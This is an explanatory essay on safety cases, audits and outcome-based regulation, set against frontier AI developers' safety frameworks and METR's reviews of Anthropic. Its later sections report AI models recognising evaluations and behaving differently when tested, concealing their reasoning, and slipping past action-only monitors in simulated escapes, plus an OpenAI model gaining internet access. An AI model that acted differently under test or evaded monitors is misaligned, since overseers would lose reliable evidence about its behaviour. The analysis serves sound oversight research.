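| Reader | The public and state officials | The public and state officials | The AI Office; the public may see only a summary |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
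| What officials can enforce | Mainly whether the company follows its framework | Mainly whether the company follows its framework | Whether the framework is adequate, as well as whether the company follows it |

The European fines are for breaking the AI Act, since the code itself is voluntary.

California lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities and how it protects its models from theft, but the company decides what to promise on each. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

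A new offshore platform in Britain could not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case, so the regulator could send back a vague one. Neither American state requires a company to have its framework accepted before it releases a model.

The state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

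### Why the documents are likely to be vague

AI developers have no rate base, so they don't meet the first condition for gold-plating, which is that someone else pays. They also don't need extensive documentation to win approval, because nobody has to approve their models. This suggests they will write about as much as the law requires and leave themselves room to change their minds.

Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its next model will be dangerous enough to require a three-month delay, which would cost $2 billion. A firm promise to delay such a model costs the company $400 million on average, while a promise to consider appropriate measures costs nothing and probably meets California's requirements just as well.

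If the company makes the firm promise and breaks it, California can fine it $1 million per violation. Early in 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A company may still keep its promises to protect its reputation with customers and staff, but the Californian fine adds little incentive. The European fine could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which is enough to affect the decision.

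Documentation requirements might also keep smaller firms out of the industry. A compliance team that costs $2 million a year uses 0.4% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million a year, and 0.01% for one that brings in $20 billion. California limits this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The safeguards may cost far more than the documents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. This cost rises with a company's size, so it favors large companies less than a fixed legal bill does. It also gives every company a reason not to promise such safeguards in a legally enforceable document.

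### What the frameworks promise

Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where leading developers had promised governments that they would do so. Stelling and colleagues scored these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. They also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had promised on each criterion:

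| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Judging how serious they are | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is responsible | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could score three times the median by copying promises its rivals had already made, so ignorance of good practice can't fully explain the low scores. The gap is widest on responsibility, where companies can borrow methods from older industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, and left it unclear who could make the final decision.

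All 12 companies scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would be measured. By contrast, Britain's nuclear regulator and its critics can argue over whether 0.02 mSv a year is too strict because that threshold is written down as a number.

The scores cover what companies promised, not whether they kept their promises or whether the promised measures would work. A company could raise its score by adding commitments to the document and changing nothing else. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, also led the earlier paper that supplied the standard. A panel with a different idea of good risk management might have ranked the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be practical while the technology is so uncertain. Their results are good evidence that the documents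 are vague, but much weaker evidence that the companies are careless.

A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and uses evidence up to early June. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven researchers and governance experts to grade each company and averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. None of the other five received higher than a D.

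Five companies, including the four with the best grades, had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The law may have produced longer documents without firmer commitments, although commercial competition could have weakened the promises even if there had been no law.

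The grades are weak evidence on whether compliance costs hold back small firms. Cohere and the French company Mistral did badly, but so did Elon Musk's company xAI, which can presumably afford compliance staff. The grades also depend on more than the documents. Neither of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had published a framework, but both received a D− for frameworks, mostly because of the rules they face in China.

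### Disputed promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, records changes to AI companies' safety policies and cases where it thinks a company has broken one. Gallagher describes cases at four companies, three of which involve disputes about what a promise meant.

In February 2026 OpenAI released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its hacking ability as "high". The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability, so on its reading it couldn't reliably tell whether the safeguards were required. Two outside commentators thought the original wording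 was clear.

Google promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". The same month, it updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher takes this as a sign that users had already been running an unannounced model.

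xAI made the most precise promise of the three. It said that it wouldn't release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a programming model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for writing code. Gallagher reports that a later xAI model scored 49%. Unlike Gujarat's cluster of readings just below the legal limit, a single score like this could easily be honest.

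Gallagher is a critic of these companies and chose cases that support her argument, so her cases don't show how often companies keep their promises. No court or regulator has ruled on any of them. But in each case, the company decided for itself what its promise meant and that it could go ahead with the release.

In Anthropic's case, the dispute is over which document the law should apply to. The company's central promise in its detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause if a model gained certain abilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to satisfy the law. Only the thinner document had legal force, and it contained few commitments that Anthropic could break. In February 2026 the company removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

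In May, OpenAI (2026) published its own separate legal document and said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law. The legal document covers models released to outsiders and, OpenAI says, "in some cases" the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

Keeping two documents may do some good because it lets a company describe ambitious plans without guaranteeing them. If every sentence in the detailed policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would probably remove the most useful ones. But customers and politicians may read the ambitious document and assume that the law enforces it.

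Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason for dropping the promise to pause. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments because of it. German banks under similar pressure did understate their risks. A firm promise can therefore bias the test that is supposed to trigger it if the company does its own testing. Dropping the promise removes that pressure, but also the public's main assurance that the company would stop.

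The policy analyst Dean Ball sees SB 53's flexibility as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write the technical details, but points out that American companies don't write their own accounting rules. An independent board of experts does, under a federal regulator. A similar arrangement could make an AI framework harder to weaken, but would depend on experts agreeing on which measures work.

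### An outside check on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which are much closer to safety cases than its legal document is. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found almost all of the material meaningfully new, so the length doesn't seem to be padding. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims, lists reasons the argument might be wrong, and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

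In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in some of its operations. The lapse affected 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A document that reveals such a failure is more than box-ticking, but the failure also shows that a company can announce a safeguard and leave it off for most of a year.

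Another part of the report dealt with how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find and correct dangers in each new model. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, the company reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

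- It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI, rather than extra computing power or other resources, is a plausible cause.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, a fuller version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

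The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered here because Anthropic had set its threshold at 2 and phrased the public sentence so that readers would place the company below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but it corrected the reported pace of research and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

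METR could make this correction because its staff had spent 11 weeks working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. An index of test scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing it gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply when nobody can measure the rate of improvement more precisely than this.

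On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had already argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny helped prompt the announcement, but Anthropic had said before METR published that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, so it may have been about to announce this anyway.

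METR took no payment from Anthropic, which removes the main weakness of the old audits in Gujarat, but it still depended on Anthropic for access. METR acknowledged that criticising the company's redactions could lose it access to companies in future. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other research.

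Readers can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about rivals is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a regulator bound by secrecy. British companies usually keep their safety cases confidential too, but the regulator still reads them.

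Anthropic had even more control over an earlier METR review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a right of veto weakens even a favourable review. If a company orders ten reviews, four are critical and it blocks three of those, the public sees six favourable reviews and one critical one. METR's later agreement at least let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them.

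Anthropic has also revised documents after criticism. METR (2026) reviewed a February report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and received a new version on 3 March. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that AI-driven research posed little risk of catastrophe, and expected the company to update the public version in line with METR's comments. These reviews improved the documents, but it is harder to tell whether they changed any model or safeguard.

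The November review also came 12 weeks after the report it corrected. If research was moving twice as fast as before, those 12 weeks were equivalent to nearly six months of progress at the old rate.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has begun to use the term "safety case". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

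OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the resulting changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually try to find weaknesses in the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

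For a training run, a very simple safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the model can't cause serious harm outside the company during training.
- Argument: it has no route to the internet, and staff can stop it quickly if it finds one.
- Evidence: attempts to break through the barriers, and timed tests of the halt system.
- Assumption: the attempts have covered every route that the model could find.

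Someone can test the halt system by ordering a stop at a random moment and timing it, much as an engineer can trip the depot's valve. The assumption is harder to test, because a more capable model may find a route that neither the staff nor the previous model found. The document also needs revising during training, because training changes the model's abilities.

Writing the safety case before training continues is an advantage, because OpenAI can still change the training run before the dangerous model exists. The Nimrod's safety case came more than 30 years after the aircraft's design, when any repair meant altering a whole fleet. But OpenAI's staff write the safety case and its managers decide whether to accept it, while every week of delay helps its rivals. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group. The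 11-day pause shows that the company will sometimes accept a delay, at least after an incident.

Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework as its Astra model approached the "critical" level for hacking ability. A company learns a lot about a danger as it gets close, so this may be the best time to improve a rule. It is also when the company has the most to lose by keeping a strict one. Outsiders can tell whether a company is improving a rule or avoiding it only if the company publishes the old threshold, the new one and its reasons for the change. Anthropic's August report did at least list its changed thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons.

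David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson was well placed to know whether the reports matched what went on inside the company, so his criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's. But his complaint about culture doesn't identify a false statement in any particular report, and OpenAI's reply is equally general. An outside reviewer could have tested both by comparing draft reports with the published versions and asking who made the changes.

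### Models that suspect a test

Unlike the depot's diesel tank, an AI model can act differently if it recognises that it is being tested, much as the drivers can remove their wedge before an inspector arrives. The model may recognise a test because the scenario involves an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to steal a password.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic had already warned, in the limitations of its August report, that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

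The effect on a safety document can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of situations when it thinks nobody is testing it, and always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of the scenarios, then

measured misbehaviour = (1 − *s*) × *p*

With *p* at 5% and *s* at 96%, the measured rate is 0.2%, and the document understates the danger by a factor of 25.

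Suppose the company runs 100 scenarios and sees no misbehaviour. A model that misbehaved 5% of the time and never suspected a test would have a 0.6% chance of producing this result. If the model suspected a test in 96% of scenarios and behaved well in those, the chance would be 82%. Someone who initially put the probability that the model was dangerous in this way at 10%, and otherwise thought it harmless, should lower that estimate to less than 0.1% in the first case but only to about 8% in the second.

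Running more tests of the same kind raises the chance of catching this model only slowly. To be 95% sure of catching it at least once, the company would need about 60 scenarios if the model never suspected a test, and about 1,500 if it suspected one 96% of the time. Doubling the number of test results in a document may therefore make it look much stronger without adding much evidence.

This calculation shows the worst case. The institute's figure of 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the results were worthless, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. However, a model may also suspect a test without saying so.

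Developers have tried to work around the problem by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The institute found that this method is becoming less reliable, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. In trials where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that checked only their actions. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

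Records of ordinary use avoid part of the problem because the model is doing real work. Anthropic's report describes automated systems that review how its staff have used its models. Such records can reveal frequent bad behaviour but can't rule out an act that a model would attempt only once, when it had a good chance of succeeding.

Changing who pays the auditor doesn't solve this either. Gujarat's back-checks worked because a second engineer could sample the same chimney and get an accurate reading. If a model detects the company's test, it may well detect the auditor's too, and both testers would then honestly report the same misleading result.

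### How far could an auditor go?

The most detailed proposal for outside checks comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions:

- At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the starting point for all frontier AI.
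- At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 demand progressively stronger evidence. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

The scale would make it easier to compare reviews that now look alike from outside. METR's October review relied on a single document, while its November assessment drew on 11 weeks of data and interviews. A newspaper might describe both as independent reviews of Anthropic, although the second gives much stronger assurance. Even in November, though, METR worked from the company's records, could not try the unreleased models and had to accept the cancellation of the check on computing power.

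An assurance level describes the audit, not the model, so a company could earn AAL-2 for a thorough audit that found its safeguards were poor. Customers might still read the label as a safety rating, as some do with ISO 27001. The result also depends on the standard the auditors apply. Brundage and colleagues want them to use regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. That would help where those policies are weak, but Stelling and colleagues found that the best practices of 12 companies combined would score only 54%.

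The proposal addresses several weaknesses in older audits. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, cooling-off periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a public body to supervise the auditors. They also want audit findings to expire once the system has changed too much. They are less definite about payment, saying the industry should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, but not requiring random assignment or a central fund for any assurance level. An audit could therefore have excellent access and still come from a firm that hopes the company will hire it again. Several authors also work for organisations that might carry out or benefit from such audits, including METR and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the market growing.

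Cost is probably not the main obstacle to these audits. METR's visit took about half a year of one person's working time and mostly addressed a single question. If auditors put the same effort into four kinds of risk at each of five companies twice a year, they would need about 21 full-time people. But few people have both the expertise and independence from the companies, and Brundage and colleagues warn that expanding too quickly could turn the audits into a checkbox exercise. OpenAI announced that it has backed two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

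## Regulating results, and the problem of rare disasters

Auditors examine a company's safeguards, but a regulator applying an outcome-based rule looks at its results. Utility regulators turned to such rules to counter gold-plating.

### Price caps and total spending

Under a price cap, the regulator fixes prices several years ahead and the company keeps whatever it saves. Lecture slides by the economist Schrimpf give the usual formula:

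next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − *X*)

*X* is the yearly gain in efficiency that the regulator expects. With inflation at 3% and *X* at 2%, a price of £100 rises to £101 regardless of what the company spends. In Schrimpf's British example, the regulator resets the cap on electricity distributors' running costs every five years. The company keeps its savings only until the reset, as American companies do between rate cases. A cut that saves £10 million a year is worth £50 million to the company if made in the first year of the period but only £10 million if made in the fifth, so the company may put off a late cut until the next period.

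In *Designing incentive regulation in the electricity sector*, Brown and Sappington (2023) conclude from earlier studies that rules of this kind have reduced costs substantially. The rules still involve paperwork, because the regulator needs reliable accounts, and people to audit them, before it can set the next cap (Joskow 2014, *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*).

Price caps can also leave the capital bias of the Averch–Johnson model in place. If a company keeps what it saves on wages but earns a return on equipment, it still gains by replacing staff with equipment. The *Methodology review* prepared for ARERA, Italy's energy regulator, describes a remedy that treats both kinds of spending alike. The regulator adds them together as total expenditure ("totex"), lets the company recover a fixed share at once ("fast money"), and adds the rest to the asset base ("slow money").

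Suppose the slow share is 70%. A company that spends £10 million then adds £7 million to its asset base, whether the money goes on a cable or on repair crews. If the regulator has allowed £10 million for a job, the company does it for £8 million, and the two sides split the saving equally, the company keeps £1 million. Its asset base is £1.4 million smaller than if it had spent the full £10 million, but if the allowed return is two percentage points above the cost of capital, this loses it only £28,000 a year. It therefore has good reason to choose the cheaper method.

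Britain has used totex in its RIIO controls for gas and electricity networks, introduced in 2013. RIIO stands for setting revenue using incentives to deliver innovation and outputs, according to Ofgem's *Decision* (2018). The latest round, set out in Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations overview* (2025), combines spending allowances with targets for what the networks must deliver. The consultancy Oxera (2025) puts the allowances approved in advance at £43.3 billion.

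These controls give a company less reason to inflate its spending but more reason to inflate its forecast. In an example from CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018), HSE's safety rules had given gas networks more discretion over how they replaced old iron pipes, but Ofgem's allowances still assumed the earlier, more expensive approach. The networks could therefore underspend without becoming more efficient. They may also have collected a second reward, because new pipes leak less gas and Ofgem paid separately for reducing leaks.

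### Shorter bills and longer power cuts

A distributor can also save money by employing fewer repair crews, but its customers then wait longer for power to return. *Incentive regulation, service quality, and standards in U.S. electricity distribution* (Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka, 2010) tests for this effect using data from 78 American utilities for 1993 to 1999. Power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation, though they didn't clearly become more frequent. A likely reason is that storms bring down lines whatever the company does, while repair time depends on how many crews are available.

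The effect largely disappeared where regulators had set explicit quality standards alongside the price rules. The multitask model would predict this, since a company that earns money for low costs but not for reliability will neglect reliability.

American telephone companies had a more mixed experience. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) found that companies under incentive regulation installed new lines faster and received fewer reports of trouble. But they also kept fewer installation appointments and took longer to fix reported problems.

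A quality standard usually consists of a measure, such as the average minutes without power per customer, and a penalty for missing a target. *Review and analysis of service quality plan structure* (Hanser, Sappington and Zarakas, 2013) describes standards used for National Grid's companies in Massachusetts. The companies pay the penalties to their customers but can use a good result on one measure to offset a penalty on another in the same period. A company could therefore let one kind of service decline if improving another is cheaper.

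*Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2003 and 2019. After regulators tied money to reliability, the average time without power fell by 40% and the number of power cuts by 45%. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway as the networks modernised, but the falls are large. Targets also need current data. CEPA found that Ofgem had based one of its schemes for reducing power cuts on outdated data, which creates a risk of paying companies for improvements they have already made.

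Regulating power cuts by results is feasible because there are so many of them. If each of a network's million customers loses power once a year, the regulator has a million interruptions to study. But a single oil platform may never have a major fire, even if it is dangerous.

### The rule of three

How much does a clean record prove? Suppose that each system, such as a platform or a reactor, has the same small yearly chance *r* of a disaster, and that disasters happen independently. One system running for one year is a system-year. The chance of getting through *n* system-years without a disaster is about

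e^(−*rn*)

A statistician can ask how high *r* could be before a clean record would be surprising, which by convention means a chance of less than 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the upper limit on the yearly rate is

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

Doctors use the same rule for complications they haven't yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) say in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that it works when there are more than about 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can say only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

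To show in this way that disasters happen less than once in 10,000 system-years, an industry needs 30,000 system-years without one. Britain's 217 offshore installations around the time of Cullen's report would have needed 138 years to accumulate that many. One disaster during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 system-years.

Even a safe industry would probably fail this test. If its true rate were one disaster in 20,000 system-years, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of reaching 30,000 system-years without a disaster. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 585,000. A regulator that insisted on this proof would reject many industries that met its standard.

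The calculation is also valid only if the systems stay the same. Ten AI companies with one frontier model each would need 3,000 years, but they replace their models every few months. Counting conversations instead of years gives a far larger sample, but a million ordinary conversations provide little evidence of what a model would do when someone asks for help with a weapon.

A regulator can ask for a shorter record if it has other evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses how to combine a record that contains no events with what people already know. In a simple version, a regulator might judge that its existing knowledge of a design is worth 20,000 disaster-free system-years, and then ask for only 10,000 more. But somebody has to justify the 20,000 using component tests, the history of similar plants and an analysis of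 what could go wrong, and that justification would look a lot like a safety case.

### New Zealand's leaking buildings

Outcome-based rules can fail when a bad result takes years to appear, even if it is common. On 1 January 1993, New Zealand replaced its detailed building standards with a performance-based code, which is a set of outcome-based rules. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* says the government hoped the code would encourage innovation and efficiency.

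From the mid-1990s, builders in New Zealand put up thousands of buildings that let in water, according to *Weathertight homes*, a case study by MBIE, the government department now responsible for building rules. It attributes the problem to a "perfect storm" of causes, including the change of code. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that the problems created a liability of NZ$11.3 billion. Other estimates go as high as NZ$23 billion.

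An article in the trade magazine Building Today defends the code on the grounds that not one leaky building complied with it. On this view, the standard was fine and the people who should have enforced it failed. The article also mentions that the official ready-made designs barely covered three types of wall cladding and didn't effectively cover windows. The government had assumed that architects and designers would work out the rest.

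The defence is right about what the code required, but an inspector can't enforce a result that isn't visible yet. A wall that will leak in a few years may be dry on the day the builder finishes it. Under the old standards, an inspector could at least have compared the wall with a drawing. Suppose a builder completes 20 houses a year and rot takes six years to show. By the time the first owner complains, the builder has put up 120 houses the same way.

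*Weathertight buildings and performance-based regulation* attributes part of the failure to poor feedback. Local authorities each applied the code separately, and what one learned didn't readily reach the others. The paper also distinguishes risks that people could have estimated from uncertainty about how the new system would work, and argues that New Zealand had no effective process for dealing with that uncertainty.

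National oversight didn't make up for this. *The BIA and leaky buildings* describes a court case over North Shore City Council's allegation that the Building Industry Authority had found its inspection methods sound in 1995, then strongly criticised the same methods in 2003, after the crisis had emerged. If the allegation is correct, the authority reviewed the council's inspections without recognising that they would miss leaks.

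### Good injury figures at Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City, by contrast, measured the wrong result. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. BP set up an independent panel under former secretary of state James Baker at the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents.

The panel found that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries before the explosion, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. But BP had wrongly taken its injury figures as evidence about process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. According to a Department of Energy (2007) advisory on the accident, the injury data gave BP a false sense of confidence.

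A refinery can reduce injuries by adding handrails and making people wear gloves, and neither will stop a vessel from overfilling. Suppose that 40 workers a year are hurt in falls and other small accidents, and that there is a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would injure 180. The company halves the small accidents but puts off maintenance, which doubles the chance of an explosion:

| | Before | After |
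|---|---|---|
| Injuries in a year without an explosion | 40 | 20 |
| Yearly chance of an explosion | 1% | 2% |
| Average injuries a year, including explosions | 41.8 | 23.6 |
| Average deaths a year, if an explosion kills 15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

In 98 years out of 100, the company's managers would see only that injuries had halved. They wouldn't see the danger if they added the explosions to the average either, because the total still falls. They would have to look at the chance of an explosion separately, and they can't get that from a yearly count.

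*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) begins by saying that process accidents are preventable. Nancy Leveson, who later argued against safety cases, was one of the panel's 11 members. The panel found serious deficiencies in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. CSB told BP to improve how it reported incidents and to adopt new safety indicators.

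### Counting near misses

Near misses, events that could have become an accident but didn't, are an obvious choice for such an indicator. They are more common than disasters and more closely related to them than sprained ankles are. At the diesel depot, a near miss might be a tank that almost overflows before a driver notices. The link to the accident rate is

accidents per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes an accident

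If the tank nearly overflows four times a year, and one time in 100 nobody notices soon enough, it will overflow once every 25 years on average. Staff can count the near misses from a log, but the one in 100 has to be estimated by reasoning about what stops a near miss from getting worse, such as the shut-off valve and the driver's attention. If the valve no longer works and the true figure is one in ten, the tank will overflow every two and a half years on average, even though the log still shows four near misses a year.

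The company usually writes the log, so it can make itself look safer by recording less. American nuclear power plants used to send their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a quarterly assessment of their own security. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that none of the 104 plants reported a security problem in 2001, 2002 or the first half of 2003. Yet the NRC's inspectors had recorded 72 security violations in 2000 and 2001. They found one guard asleep on duty for more than half an hour, and another who had falsified logs to show that he had checked doors when he was in a different part of the plant.

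The plants had to report only the most serious problems, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that they lied. But the NRC also treated all 72 violations as minor and requiring no written reply. It rated the plant with the sleeping guard as meeting its security objectives.

Penalizing high counts makes under-reporting worse, while rewarding reports can produce many trivial entries. A regulator can instead use a measure that is hard to dispute. The NRC now uses one security indicator, the share of time that intrusion detectors are working, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Inspectors can check this figure against equipment records, but a working detector is useful only if guards respond to its alarms.

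### Drills that aren't a surprise

A drill measures how quickly and how well people respond to a particular event, and it works best when they don't know it is coming. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, reported on tests in 2011 and 2012 of the guards who protect the US energy secretary. Examiners had told the guards about the tests in advance and coached them on the correct answers. The guards also automatically passed sections that they hadn't completed.

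At a site with armed guards, a completely unannounced attack drill could get somebody shot, and the site needs a second team to protect it during the drill. The NRC used to give plants up to 12 months' notice so that they could arrange the second team. As a compromise, Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, recorded where the guards were at a given moment and began the exercise with guards in those positions, which made it harder to bring in extra people.

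Y-12 had good reason to tighten its rules. In June 2003 it staged four mock attacks. A computer simulation had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious, and an investigation found that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) called the results "tainted".

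Several current and former guards told the inspectors that cheating went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and had replaced weaker guards with the best ones. Participants wore laser sensors that registered simulated gunshots, and some had allegedly covered the sensors with mud or Vaseline, or put the batteries in backwards. The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to confirm it, and two employees whom the guards named denied leaking information. The security contractor had also helped plan the tests of its own guards.

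The manager could tell that something was wrong because he had a written prediction to compare with the result. Without one, four victories would have looked like excellent security. A prediction written before a test, with the reasons for it, is one of the more useful things a safety document can contain.

### Mock attacks on nuclear power stations

The NRC has run similar exercises at commercial reactors since 1991. A team of mock attackers tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The exercise tests whether the guards can stop a particular attack, which is a much more direct measure of the danger than a count of broken detectors.

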